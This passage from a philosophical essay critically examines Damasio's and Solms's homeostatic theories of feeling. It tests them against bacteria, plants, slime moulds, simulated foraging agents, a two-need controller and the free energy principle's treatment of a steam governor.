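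Plants probably do not have such a map either. Dołȩga, Siekierski and Cleeremans (2023) argue that researchers could show that plants are sentient only by finding mechanisms that perform the same functions as those behind feeling in animals. They see no clear evidence that plants integrate information about their own states, their movements and their surroundings. This is a better reason for excluding plants than their lack of neurons, because it concerns what neurons do. It would no longer apply if botanists discovered such a map in plants.

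The same definition also covers machines. A modern laptop has temperature sensors at several points on its processor and can slow down the parts that get too hot. This gives it a simple map of its own interior, which records the size and location of a disturbance and triggers a correction. The self-maintaining robot could have a much more detailed map, showing the charge, temperature and wear of every component. Damasio and Carvalho write of neural maps, which excludes both machines, but calling the maps neural does not explain why a map in a chip could not do the same job.

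### Comingling without mapping

Interoceptive fibres largely lack myelin, a fatty sheath that insulates nerve fibres and speeds up their signals. In mammals, around 80% of the fibres in the vagus have no myelin and the rest have little. (This figure is separate from the 80% that carry signals to the brain.) Damasio and Carvalho give speeds of 1 to 8 metres per second for the thin fibres of the spinal route, compared with 14 to 60 for well-insulated fibres that serve the external senses.

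Bare fibres can exchange signals with their surroundings without synapses, the specialised junctions between neurons. Singer and Damasio describe how chemicals released by nearby tissue, or carried in the blood, can act on a fibre anywhere along its length. Experiments on the vagus have confirmed such effects for serotonin and several other substances. The resulting voltage change may be too weak to trigger a nerve impulse but can still change how much transmitter the neuron releases. The signal is therefore graded, unlike the all-or-nothing impulses of insulated fibres, and Singer and Damasio compare it to analogue computing.

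Tightly packed fibres may also influence one another through their electric fields (ephaptic coupling). Researchers have observed this elsewhere in the nervous system. Singer and Damasio think it plausible in the interoceptive system but say it still needs to be confirmed there.

The few small brain regions outside the blood–brain barrier are also exposed. One of them, the area postrema, detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting. Another, the subfornical organ, senses salt and helps regulate the body's water.

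Damasio and Damasio call comingling the main feature responsible for homeostatic feelings. But if comingling were sufficient for feeling, the overgeneration problem would get worse, because cells are wholly exposed to their own chemistry. Nothing separates the enzymes that regulate a bacterium from the chemical conditions inside it. Immune cells are surrounded by one another's cytokines, and abscisic acid spreads through leaves, which have no nerves.

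Some animals also have elaborate chemical signalling but no neurons. *The chemical brain hypothesis for the origin of nervous systems* (Jékely, 2021) describes placozoans, flat animals about a millimetre across. One species has more than ten neuropeptides (small signalling proteins that neurons use in other animals), each made by a different type of cell. Jékely proposes that such networks evolved before synapses. If so, signalling outside synapses may be the older way for animal cells to communicate, and it is not a special feature of feeling.

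Damasio has sometimes come close to locating the basis of feeling in single cells. Scientific American's *Oliver Sacks, Antonio Damasio and Others Debate Christof Koch* reports a proposal by Damasio and four other scholars that consciousness may rest on the way animal cells open and close themselves to the outside world. Damasio and Carvalho likewise use "sentience" for a process in individual neurons, which becomes a feeling only when many neurons act together. Bacteria and plant cells also have membranes that open and close, so this proposal needs the requirement that a system map its own body, or something like it, to exclude them.

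Comingling is also a poor guide to which neurons produce feelings in other animals. Damasio thinks octopuses and bumblebees are conscious, but like most invertebrates they have no myelin, so the fibres that serve an octopus's vision lack it just as those that serve its stomach do. Damasio and Carvalho even list the mammalian nerve for smell among the places where ephaptic coupling probably occurs, though they do not count smells as feelings.

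### Why require both

Together, the two conditions give more plausible results. Requiring a map excludes bacteria, plants and immune systems, and requiring comingling excludes the laptop. But Putnam's rule about the swarm of bees also gave the intended results, so Damasio needs a reason to think that mapping and comingling jointly produce feeling.

Damasio's reason is that the nervous system lies inside the body it represents and can change what it represents, whereas an eye is separate from the tree it sees. After an injury, for example, the brain can release substances that reduce the pain. Lundh quotes Damasio as calling feelings "hybrids", belonging to both body and brain, with little distance between the feeling and what is felt. *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021) argues that this direct interaction between body and nervous system plausibly explains the subjective quality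 of feelings and why they are conscious.

The interaction may help explain why a feeling seems to be about oneself, but not why there is a feeling at all, because the unfelt reflex that regulates blood pressure involves the same interaction. Signals from the aorta travel through the vagus nerve to the nucleus tractus solitarius, and the brainstem then changes the pressure that produced them. Mapping and comingling are therefore not sufficient for feeling, even in people, and Damasio would need to add a condition that this reflex doesn't meet.

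Feelings can also reflect the state of the body less closely than Damasio suggests. The volunteer in the breath-holding experiment felt relief while their blood gases were getting worse. Damasio could reply that the relief reflected another bodily state, the stretching of the lungs. That is probably right, but it means the brain had weighed one signal against another, as it does in ordinary perception.

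It is also unclear what comingling adds to a good map. Suppose surgeons replaced the bare fibres of the vagus with insulated wires that delivered exactly the same signals. The map in the brainstem would not change, and the person would still complain of hunger and look for food. It is hard to believe that the hunger itself would be gone, because rewiring the neck and chest would then have removed a feeling without the brain registering any change.

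A defender could answer that insulated wires would not deliver the same signals, because a bare fibre samples the body's chemistry along its whole length. Damasio and Carvalho make this point, noting that fibres sensitive only at their tips would have to be far more numerous to cover the body. But on this answer comingling matters because it improves the map, so any other way of making an equally good map would do just as well, and comingling would not be a separate condition.

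### The gut, the spinal cord and the worm

The gut has its own nervous system, with hundreds of millions of neurons. A length of intestine can still push its contents along after experimenters remove it from an animal. The gut's neurons lack myelin and respond to the stretching and chemistry of the gut wall, so nerve and body are as closely mixed there as anywhere. If the simplest version of Damasio's rule, that a nervous system inside a body is enough for feeling, applied to parts of organisms, the gut might have feelings that the person doesn't share.

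Singer and Damasio treat the gut's neurons as one source of information for the interoceptive system, not as a second subject of feeling. Requiring a map of the whole body would justify this, since the gut's neurons represent at most the gut. However, a hydra, a tiny freshwater relative of the jellyfish, is little more than a gut with tentacles, and a similar net of neurons covers its whole body. It would be odd if such a net produced feeling in a hydra but not in an intestine only because the hydra has no other parts to map, so Damasio also needs to say how rich a map must be.

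The isolated spinal cord is an easier case. It receives signals from bare fibres and, as the experiments on rats showed, can learn to avoid a shock. But surgeons have cut it off from the upper brainstem, where the whole-body map first forms, so on Damasio and Carvalho's account it does not feel. Most scientists already accept that conclusion, and the mapping requirement alone gives a reason for it.

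Evidence from patients partly supports this restriction. The upper-brainstem injuries associated with coma are in the rear half, which contains the body maps, whereas damage to the front half can leave people conscious but almost completely paralysed. But the rear half also contains neurons that keep the rest of the brain awake, and damage to these neurons, rather than to the maps, might explain the comas.

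The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, all inside its body. Jékely notes that researchers have charted its network of chemical signals, which operates alongside its synapses, so the worm probably meets the condition of comingling. It backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail, so its neurons distinguish at least two parts of its body, but it is hard to say whether this amounts to a map.

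Damasio's own statements suggest that the worm feels. In a Nautilus interview, *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he declined to name the simplest conscious animal but said it would have a nervous system inside a body. Cooperman reports that a bumblebee's small clusters of neurons are enough. But a bumblebee has about a million neurons, and neither remark specifies a minimum.

Other researchers set stricter conditions for feeling. *Consciousness at sea* discusses a circuit in sea slugs and related animals that labels what they sense as rewarding or aversive and steers them towards or away from it. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt speculate that the circuit may have too few neurons to produce real affective experience. Godfrey-Smith suggests that evaluation becomes feeling only in animals that can learn to link new actions with their effects. All three would probably require more of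 the worm than a nervous system in a body. Damasio's restriction doesn't settle whether the worm feels, because he hasn't said what a map must contain.

### Machines with something like feeling

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Man and Damasio observed that engineers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask whose goals they are. They proposed machines that would, like organisms, have the goal of preserving themselves. These machines would have soft bodies, built using recent work on stretchable electronics and on materials that detect or repair damage, and would combine information from several senses.

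Man and Damasio wrote that these machines would exhibit "equivalents to feeling" and serve as a platform for studying consciousness. "Equivalents to feeling" leaves open whether the machines would feel anything. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) quotes their explanation that the robots of the time lacked feelings because nobody had designed them to represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. This explanation concerns mapping and does not mention bare nerves.

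Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) later tested part of the idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and made its learning rate, which determines how much it changes after each example, depend on the digits it saw. The digits 0 to 4 could lower the rate and 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, for example after every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the effect of the current digit. It simulated itself at both rates on recent images and chose the rate that gave more accurate results.

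The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits, so that images of a zero, for instance, counted as nines. Without swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one for every 100 images, the fixed network's accuracy fell almost to chance while the self-regulating network kept improving. The results were similar with images of clothing. The researchers did not compare their method with standard ways of adjusting the learning rate.

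Man and colleagues show that self-regulation can help a network adapt, but they do not claim that the network feels. They describe it as vulnerable to its own mistakes, because misreading a digit could lead it to choose a harmful change. In their published pseudocode, however, the network's own guess determines whether the learning rate goes up or down, so a wrong guess still has the effect the network predicted. In any case, the learning rate is a number in memory, like the simulated agent's energy and water. The network has a simple model of how it would perform, but no body to map and nothing for its signals to commingle with.

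By 2025, the emphasis had moved to comingling. Singer and Damasio argue that AI reproduces the fast, discrete processing of perception and language but has difficulty reproducing the slow, graded signals of interoception. They call this gap fundamental, but the obstacles they describe are practical. Digital computers can imitate analogue signalling, though inefficiently, and engineers are developing analogue hardware such as memristors, components whose response depends on the signals they have already carried. Singer and Damasio conclude that "current technology" cannot reproduce the full complexity of the brain, but they do not argue that no machine ever could.

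Damasio's other statements support different views on whether machines could have feelings. Lundh quotes Damasio's 2021 book as dismissing the idea that minds are independent of the material that supports them. Yet Damasio told Science News, in an interview about the same book (*‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*), that a computer that had homeostatic regulation and could sense deviations would be on the way to having feelings. He told Nautilus in 2026 that an AI with a body could develop consciousness, though not like ours, and added that machines lack the vulnerability of living things.

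These statements are consistent if the material affects what a feeling is like and more than one material can support feeling. Damasio has not said which materials can, so the restriction has several readings. The table compares them, each taken only as a necessary condition, because Damasio and Carvalho say that feeling has further requirements that they have not identified.

| Feeling requires | Bacteria and plants | Simulated agent | Self-maintaining robot |
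|---|---|---|---|
| A map of the body, in any material | Do not feel, on present evidence | Excluded, unless a simulated body counts | Undecided |
| Comingling, in any material | Undecided | Excluded | Excluded if its controller is sealed off from its body, otherwise undecided |
| Both, in any material | Do not feel, on present evidence | Excluded | Excluded with a sealed controller, undecided with exposed analogue circuits |
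| Living neurons that map a living body and comingle with it | Do not feel | Excluded | Excluded |

If one of the first three conditions were also sufficient, any machine that met it would count as having feelings. Requiring only a map is the easiest reading to defend, because it identifies something that nervous systems do and bacteria and plants apparently do not, but the robot could still count. Requiring living neurons excludes the robot, but relies on an assumption about neurons that neither mapping nor comingling supports. Even that reading would not exclude every artificial system, since engineers already build small devices powered by living muscle cells and could in principle add living neurons that map and regulate the surrounding tissue.

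## Restricting the claim to systems that rank several needs

Solms restricts his claim to systems that have to choose between their needs, whatever the systems are made of. In the *Précis*, Solms says that a single need is easy to regulate automatically, as a home heating system does by reducing one error. He expects feeling where a system has several needs that it cannot combine into one total, has to choose which to serve first, and is uncertain how to serve it because no reflex or habit fits the situation.

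Reflexes handle the needs that do not take priority. Solms's example is a frightened person who urinates without thinking about it because the need to escape has taken priority. *Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022) locates the ranking in the periaqueductal grey, a column of midbrain tissue about 14 millimetres long where error signals from many homeostatic control centres converge. Patients with damage there can wake in the morning and fall asleep at night but show no emotion or purpose. Solms's account predicts this, although the damage might instead cut off activity that other regions need to produce feelings.

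### Which needs people feel

This restriction separates the regulation people feel from the regulation they don't better than Damasio's does. The blood-pressure reflex involves both mapping and comingling, yet nobody feels it. On Solms's account, that is because the brainstem can usually correct the pressure without the person deciding anything. The same goes for blood calcium. People feel air hunger when the automatic breathing response falls short and they have to do something else.

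Solms also holds that people feel the needs their brains infer, which may differ from the needs their bodies have. For example, carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, but carbon dioxide does not build up, and the sensors in the neck respond to dissolved oxygen, which stays near normal. People with carbon monoxide poisoning can therefore pass out without feeling short of breath.

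The unfelt high blood sugar of early diabetes is harder to explain, because the automatic responses have failed and eating differently would help. Solms can say that the brain does not infer the need, but the restriction does not explain why the brain treats only some errors as needs.

The body also ranks needs without feeling. A dehydrated person sweats less in the heat, which saves water but lets the core temperature rise. The person may feel hot and thirsty, but does not decide how much to sweat. Solms can reply that this trade-off follows a fixed rule. If so, ranking several needs is not enough for feeling, and his account relies heavily on the requirement that the system be uncertain what to do.

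### Needs that do not add up

The animal in a fire that Solms and colleagues describe cannot combine eight-tenths of overheating and eight-tenths of suffocation into sixteen-twentieths of "total need". Suppose that ten-tenths of either need is fatal, and that the animal has two ways out of a burning building. One is a corridor that leads away from the flames but is full of smoke, and the other is a window that has fresh air but is close to the fire.

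| Way out | Overheating | Suffocation | Sum | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 2 | 10 | 12 | 104 |
| Window | 9 | 4 | 13 | 97 |

An animal that minimised the sum would take the corridor and die. Solms makes a similar point about fear and sleepiness. If an animal scores five-tenths for fear and nine-tenths for sleepiness, sleeping would remove most of the total. But sleeping would be a bad idea with a predator nearby, so which need should come first depends on the context.

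The example rules out a simple sum, but a single number can still lead to the right choice. Squaring each need before adding gives extra weight to whichever is closest to being fatal, so an animal that minimised the sum of squares would choose the window. Solms and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they say that any organism or artificial agent must eventually compare its options by a single criterion, but that it has to calculate the criterion from a model that keeps the needs distinct. This requirement is modest, since any device with a separate gauge for each need meets it.

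### Valence, quality and salience

Solms and colleagues argue that the states of a system that ranks its needs have three features, and that a state with all three simply is a feeling. Such a state has valence, because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal in the building and not for the universe. It has a quality, because the animal must distinguish suffocation and overheating as different kinds of problem. It is also selectively salient, because the animal attends to the need it has ranked first. They conclude that there must be something it is like to be such a system.

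Each feature can be present without feeling. A lack of oxygen is also bad for many bacteria, and Solms and colleagues acknowledge that they use "subjectivity" here "in a rather limited sense". They illustrate differences in quality with body weight and height, which differ in kind, whereas 70 and 90 kilograms differ only in amount. But a spreadsheet can keep weight and height in separate columns without experiencing either. As for salience, a computer's operating system selects which task runs next, and few people think the chosen task feels like anything to the computer.

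Requiring all three features in the same state would exclude the spreadsheet, but it would not explain why the combination should be felt. In the argument, "qualitative" first means belonging to a different category and then means having a felt character. Solms and colleagues say at the outset that they use terms such as "qualia" in a deflationary sense. Their conclusion follows if "something it is like" means only that a system has distinct states that matter to it and guide its choices, but it needs a further premise if the phrase means what Nagel meant.

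They also appeal to the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour. Jackson argued that she would learn something new on first seeing red. Solms and colleagues reply that if Mary studied affect instead, she would know that a system with these three features must have experiences. But she could work out that the system sorts, evaluates and ranks its needs without knowing what suffocation feels like, or whether the system feels it, so Jackson's puzzle would arise for affect just as it does for colour.

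A better defence is to identify feeling with function instead of trying to deduce it from function. Solms compares physiology and experience to lightning and thunder, two effects of one electrical discharge. On this view, ranking needs under uncertainty appears as brain activity from outside and as feeling from inside. Scientists often accept such identities because they explain the evidence, even if they could not have deduced them in advance. The evidence here would be that people tend to feel a need when they have to choose how to meet it. But like the other evidence for homeostatic theories, it comes from animals with brains, so it does not show whether the abstract function is enough for feeling.

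Solms allows that an unconscious mechanism might have done the same job as feeling, so a system that does the job does not necessarily feel. The theory has to say which mechanism a system must use to feel.

### Uncertainty as precision

Solms and Friston (2018), in *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, give the mechanism a mathematical form. Precision is the reliability of a signal, or the confidence a system places in it. It equals one divided by the variance, so readings that scatter widely have low precision. In their account, a system can reduce its prediction error by acting, revising its internal model, or adjusting its precision. Solms and Friston identify consciousness with the last of these and call the result "felt uncertainty".

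In a simplified version with a single error signal, the precision ω changes at a rate proportional to:

1/ω − e²

Here e is the prediction error. Precision rises when errors are smaller than the system expects from its current estimate, and falls when they are larger. For example, precision settles at 4 if errors are typically 0.5, and falls to 1 if they grow to 1. Solms and Friston propose that such changes feel good when things are going better than expected and bad when they are going worse.

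Solms and Friston do not claim that every self-regulating system can adjust precision. They note that an organism or machine could respond to errors with fixed levels of precision, as much of the human nervous system does, and say that adjusting precision is especially useful to organisms that, unlike plants, move about. Their position on single-celled organisms is less clear. They say that the states of protozoa "must entail affect", but do not claim that protozoa "feel like we do". This could mean that protozoa have different feelings, or none.

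### An agent in a simulated body

Solms and colleagues are developing a software agent on these principles. It moves around a virtual world and has to meet three distinct needs in a simulated body. One part of the program tracks the true state of the body and the world. The agent receives only limited observations from that part and sends back only actions.

The observations and actions form a Markov blanket, a set of states through which everything inside a system interacts with everything outside it. If you know the state of the blanket, you can learn nothing more about what is happening inside from what is happening outside. Similarly, a person who runs a power station from a windowless room interacts with the machinery only through gauges and levers. The agent's body lies outside its blanket, so the agent has to infer its own hunger from imperfect signals.

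Damasio explains the subjective character of feeling by the closeness of nerves and body, whereas Solms and colleagues explain it by their separation. They argue that an agent with perfect knowledge of its body would have no point of view, because its inferences could never differ from the facts. The separation explains how an agent can be wrong about itself, but a faulty fuel gauge can also be wrong. Markov blankets are also too common to distinguish systems that feel. Any device that interacts with its surroundings only through sensors and outputs has one, and Solms and Friston deny that every such system feels.

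The agent scores each possible plan by its expected free energy and favours the plans with the lowest scores. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes this score as combining the pursuit of goals and the search for information in a single quantity. A plan scores low if the agent predicts that it will lead to observations the agent prefers, such as signs of a full stomach, and if those observations will be a reliable guide to the agent's condition. On the default setting, if the agent had only two plans, with scores of 2 and 3, it would choose the first 73 per cent of the time.

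Members of the team have published two sets of experiments with agents of this kind. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) placed an agent on a grid of 36 squares with food and water. It had to manage hunger, thirst and suffocation, which increased while it stood in water. In one version, the sensor for each need was correct 65 per cent of the time. In another, the agent sharpened the sensor for the need it estimated to be most urgent. That sensor was then correct 90 per cent of the time, while the others fell to about 57 per cent. The second version survived to the end of 41 per cent of trials, and the first 20 per cent. An agent that sharpened the sensor for its least urgent need did worse than both.

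The advantage came largely from planning. When the researchers let the sharper signals improve the agent's estimates of its body but not its plans, about half of the benefit disappeared. In this experiment, each plan's score was a sum of three terms, one for each need. The sum worked because each term was a logarithm, which penalises very unwelcome states heavily, much as squaring does in the burning building example. The researchers had also switched off the part of the score that rewards gathering information, so the agent was uncertain about its body but did not choose actions to reduce that uncertainty.

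In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) restored that part of the score and made lack of oxygen fatal. Drinking now relieved thirst but used up oxygen, which the agent could recover only on land. They compared two ways to prioritise a need: making its signal more precise and making the resource that relieves it more attractive.

| Version of the agent | Average share of a 120-step episode survived |
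|---|---|
| Neither method | 56% |
| More attractive resources | 67% |
| More precise signals | 83% |
| Both | 94% |

The benefit of attractive resources alone was uncertain on the 11 original layouts of food and water, but both methods improved survival on average in a further test on 72. Grimbly and colleagues conclude that which method an animal uses cannot be told from its behaviour alone.

Although the experiment was not about feeling, its result matters for Solms's theory. Solms usually describes giving priority to a need and adjusting precision as going together, but the experiment shows that an agent can rank its needs, by making water more attractive when it is thirsty, without adjusting its precision. Such an agent would count as feeling if feeling consists in giving priority to a need, but not if it consists in adjusting precision.

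None of these agents has been shown to feel anything. Solms and colleagues describe a version of the place preference test, in which they predict that their agent would return to a place where it had received misleading signals that its needs were being met, but they report no such experiment. They write at one point that the agent's mistakes register as "distressing feelings", and elsewhere only that it could have subjective experiences. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because prioritising needs does help the agent to survive, but its feelings are still a hypothesis.

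### Slime moulds and pea roots

Organisms without neurons also make trade-offs. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends much of its life as a single giant cell with many nuclei. According to *Slime moulds use heuristics based on within patch*, light damages its nuclei and slows its growth. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Food quality and the risk of light exposure affect patch‐choice decisions*, offered slime moulds a choice between two patches of food. When both were in the shade, every slime mould, starved or not, chose the richer one. When the richer patch was in the light, the slime moulds chose it only if it was much richer than the shaded one.

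This is a real conflict between food and safety, but a simple sum could resolve it. If light counted against a patch as much as two percentage points of oatmeal counted for it, a slime mould would be indifferent between 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and 5 per cent in the light, a pair that Discover describes as having no clear winner. It would choose the lit patch if that patch had 9 per cent oatmeal, and the dark one if the lit patch had only 4 per cent. The pattern that Latty and Beekman found therefore does not show that slime moulds keep their needs distinct in the way Solms requires. A choice that no fixed weighting of food against light could explain would be better evidence.

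*Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, 2016) reports an experiment on pea plants with roots divided between two pots. According to Newsweek, one pot had a constant level of nutrients and the other a variable level. When the constant level was high enough, the plants grew most of their roots in that pot. When it was low, they grew most of them in the variable pot, which makes sense if a plant would starve on the constant level.

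The plant may do this without estimating the risk. Suppose roots grow by 0, 1 and 4 units at nutrient levels of 0, 1 and 2. A constant level of 1 produces 1 unit of growth, but alternating between 0 and 2 produces an average of 2. If growth at levels 4, 5 and 6 is 7, 8 and 8.5 units, a constant level of 5 produces 8 units, but alternating between 4 and 6 produces an average of only 7.75. The plant would appear to seek risk when nutrients are scarce and avoid it when they are plentiful, only because its growth curve bends upwards at low levels and flattens at high ones. Dener and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear responses to nitrogen, which need not have evolved to deal with variability, may explain some of their results.

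The experiment also involves only one kind of need. Leaf pores match Solms's conditions more closely, because a plant needs both water and carbon dioxide and no amount of one makes up for a lack of the other. But a plant can manage this conflict with fixed chemical responses, which Solms would count as automatic. *E. coli* is closer still to what he excludes, because signals from many attractants all change the level of one protein, CheY with phosphate attached. Slime moulds, plants and bacteria therefore do not refute the restriction, but they show that trade-offs alone are poor evidence of feeling and that Solms needs the further requirements about distinct needs and uncertainty to exclude these organisms.

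### A controller with two needs

A simple machine can meet those further requirements. For example, a sealed box might contain a control circuit that works best at 20 °C and 40 per cent humidity and fails at 40 °C or 90 per cent humidity. The power supply can run a cooler or a dehumidifier, but not both at once. The circuit measures how urgent each need is by how far the temperature or humidity has moved from its ideal value towards the point of failure.

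The sensors are noisy, so the circuit combines each new reading with its previous estimate and gives more weight to the more precise of the two. Suppose the previous temperature estimate was 30 °C, with a variance of 1, and the sensor now reads 34 °C, with a variance of 3. The new estimate is 31 °C, which gives an urgency of 0.55. For humidity, the previous estimate was 60 per cent and the new reading is 70 per cent, each with a variance of 10, so the new estimate is 65 per cent and the urgency is 0.50.

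If the errors are normally distributed, the circuit can calculate a probability of about 79 per cent that temperature is the more urgent need. It therefore runs the cooler, and switches to the dehumidifier once humidity becomes more urgent. It can also copy the foraging agent by taking more readings from the sensor for the more urgent need, since the average of several readings is more precise than a single reading. It can update its estimate of each sensor's precision using Solms and Friston's rule, which takes a line or two of code.

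This controller keeps its needs distinct, ranks them and serves one at a time. Heat is bad for it in the limited sense in which a lack of oxygen is bad for a bacterium. It has a Markov blanket, because its circuit receives only readings and sends out only commands. It is also uncertain about its own condition, which it estimates by combining noisy readings, a method engineers have used since the 1960s. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that active inference reduces to conventional methods such as optimal control if it ignores uncertainty about hidden states, but this controller takes that uncertainty into account.

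The controller does fail one of Solms's conditions. There is uncertainty about which need is more urgent but none about how to meet it, because the cooler always cools. This is easy to change by replacing the cooler with two vents that open onto different rooms, either of which may be hotter than the box. The circuit opens one vent and scores it by whether the temperature falls. If the temperature rises, the circuit lowers that vent's score and tries the other. It now does what the person in the burning building does. Solms and colleagues stress that their agent's choices depend on its own past experience, and this controller's choices do too, because it records how well each vent has worked.

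Solms and colleagues may not require this much. They describe a much simpler case than the place preference test, where something merely pushes the agent away from its preferred state and the agent has to infer its condition under uncertainty. They write that this case "may likewise be said to involve feeling". They may mean that their whole agent would feel something in this situation, so the other requirements would still apply. But they also say that the important feature of the architecture is the separation between the agent and its body. If that separation and an uncertain inference are enough, a heating controller that estimates one temperature from a noisy sensor could feel. Solms excludes domestic heating systems because they regulate a single need, and that reason would no longer apply.

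Solms could try to exclude the controller by requiring a system to have more needs. He says that complex organisms keep their needs in separate categories partly because the number of possible combinations would otherwise be unmanageable. With ten levels for each need, two needs have 100 combinations and ten needs have 10 billion. But a threshold based on complexity might exclude his own team's agent too. In the later experiment, hunger and thirst had 11 levels each and oxygen had 7, which makes 847 states of the body, or 30,492 counting the agent's position on the grid. If the agent knew its condition, an ordinary computer could store the best move for each one. Solms would also need a reason to think that feeling begins at the threshold he chose.

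The table shows which of four machines would have feelings under each interpretation of the restriction, if that interpretation were both necessary and sufficient for feeling. The last column covers a self-maintaining robot that has a separate control loop for each need and treats its sensor readings as accurate.

| Feeling requires | Bimetallic thermostat | Two-need controller | Solms and colleagues' agent | Robot with separate loops |
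|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring one disturbance under uncertainty | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| Ranking distinct needs under uncertainty about its condition | Excluded | Admitted | Admitted | Excluded |
| The same, and uncertainty about which action will work | Excluded | Admitted only with the vents | Admitted | Excluded |
| More needs than a stored table could handle | Excluded | Excluded | Probably excluded | Excluded |

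Solms treats the condition as sufficient. He and Friston set out to specify "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being", and in the *Précis* he concludes that engineers could in principle build a conscious machine. He also seems to treat it as necessary, since he reserves sentience for systems that have to question the world about their own survival. That view excludes chatbots because, as Solms and colleagues say of language models, they have no needs of their own.

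The restriction admits machines that rank several needs, and Solms welcomes that result. But a box with two sensors and two vents seems to qualify. Solms could accept that the box has a very simple feeling, which would be consistent with his view that feeling depends on function rather than material. Most people, though, would find a feeling box about as hard to believe in as a feeling thermostat, and the argument from function to feeling is not strong enough to persuade them.

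## Restricting the claim to systems that predict

Solms's restriction admits a box with two sensors and two vents. Another way to narrow the claim is to require prediction. A bimetallic thermostat responds only to the present temperature, whereas a person can put on a coat before going out into the cold. But the most general theory of prediction applies to far more than animals.

### The free energy principle

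Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, starts from the fact that living things keep returning to a small number of their possible states. A person gets up, brushes their teeth and drinks coffee every morning, and their heart and lungs repeat much shorter cycles. On average, such a system moves towards the states it is most likely to be in, much as water flows downhill. Friston therefore describes the system as minimising surprise, which in information theory means the negative logarithm of an event's probability rather than an emotion.

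An organism cannot calculate its surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of its sensory input. Variational free energy is a substitute that it can calculate. It depends on a generative model, which specifies how probable each hidden condition x is and how probable each input y is under that condition. It also depends on the system's current beliefs about x, written q(x):

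F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | y)] − ln p(y)

The last term is the surprise. The term before it measures how far the system's beliefs are from those that the model and the input justify. It is zero if the two sets of beliefs match and positive otherwise, so the free energy F is never lower than the surprise. F also equals the average of ln q(x) − ln p(x, y) over the system's beliefs, which involves only the beliefs, the model and the input.

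Suppose a system's model is that its body is too cold 10 per cent of the time, and that a sensor fires in 80 per cent of those cases and 20 per cent of the others. Under this model the sensor fires 26 per cent of the time, so the surprise when it fires is −ln 0.26, or 1.35. If the system still believes there is a 10 per cent chance that it is too cold, its free energy is 1.47. Perception can reduce this by raising the belief to the correct figure of 31 per cent, which brings free energy down to 1.35, the lowest any belief can achieve while the sensor is firing. Action can reduce it further. If the system warms itself until the sensor stops firing, and updates its beliefs, free energy falls to 0.30.

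According to the free energy principle, anything that keeps its form behaves as if it were minimizing prediction error. Friston applies the principle to every process with measurable, recurring characteristics. This includes a drop of oil in water, whose size stays the same from one measurement to the next, but not a drop of ink, which disperses. It also includes viruses, and even natural selection, which Friston describes as testing organisms the way a statistician tests models.

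This makes the overgeneration objection harder to answer. If everything that keeps its form counts as inferring its own condition, requiring inference excludes even fewer systems than requiring homeostasis did, so it would not help a homeostatic theorist exclude the thermostat.

The free energy principle does not itself attribute feeling to oil drops. Wiese and Friston (2021) state in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle* that it is not a theory of consciousness. Wiese (2024) adds in *Artificial consciousness* that the principle applies only to systems that meet certain mathematical conditions, and that it only redescribes processes scientists already believe in. The overgeneration objection applies to anyone who identifies feeling with minimising free energy. Friston can seem to do this because he calls viruses "sentient", although he denies that they are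 conscious.

### The steam governor

A centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a fairly steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens again. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in the 1990s as an example of control without internal representation, since no part of it measures the speed and calculates how far to move the valve.

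Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, modelled the governor as an agent that minimises free energy. They treat the angle of the arms, ψ, as its sensory input, which is a noisy reading of a hidden condition of the engine. In the generative model, this condition tends to return to ψ₀, the angle at which the arms settle. The free energy is then:

F ≈ ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π₁π₂)]

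Here μ is the estimate of the hidden condition, μ′ is the estimate of how fast it is changing, and α is the rate at which the model predicts the condition will return to ψ₀. The precisions π₁ and π₂ measure confidence in the reading and in the model, respectively. The first squared term is the error between the reading and the estimate, and the second is the error between the estimate and what the model predicts.

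Baltieri and colleagues assume that α is very large. The estimate then moves to ψ₀ almost at once and stays there, so the second error disappears. Apart from a constant, this leaves:

F ≈ ½π₁(ψ − ψ₀)²

The governor can now reduce its free energy only by acting. This formula gives a rule for action that matches the standard equation for the engine near its steady speed, in which the speed falls at a rate proportional to ψ − ψ₀. In active inference terms, the governor predicts that its arms will be at ψ₀ and adjusts the valve to make the prediction come true.

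Some of the steps that produce this match are odd. To make the equations agree, Baltieri and colleagues make the precision of the reading inversely proportional to the inertia of the engine's flywheel, so a heavier flywheel counts as a less reliable sensor. They also note that someone could reverse the roles and treat the engine as an agent that controls its observations of the governor. They conclude that the generative model belongs to the scientist. Looking for it inside the governor would be a mistake, like supposing that an electron must calculate its distance from another electron before repelling it.

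*A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between being a model and having one, which could be used to restrict the claim. The governor is a model of its environment from an observer's point of view, but it does not have one. A brain that generates predictions and compares them with its input is better described as having a model. Scientists are justified in attributing a model to a system if doing so leads to new, testable predictions.

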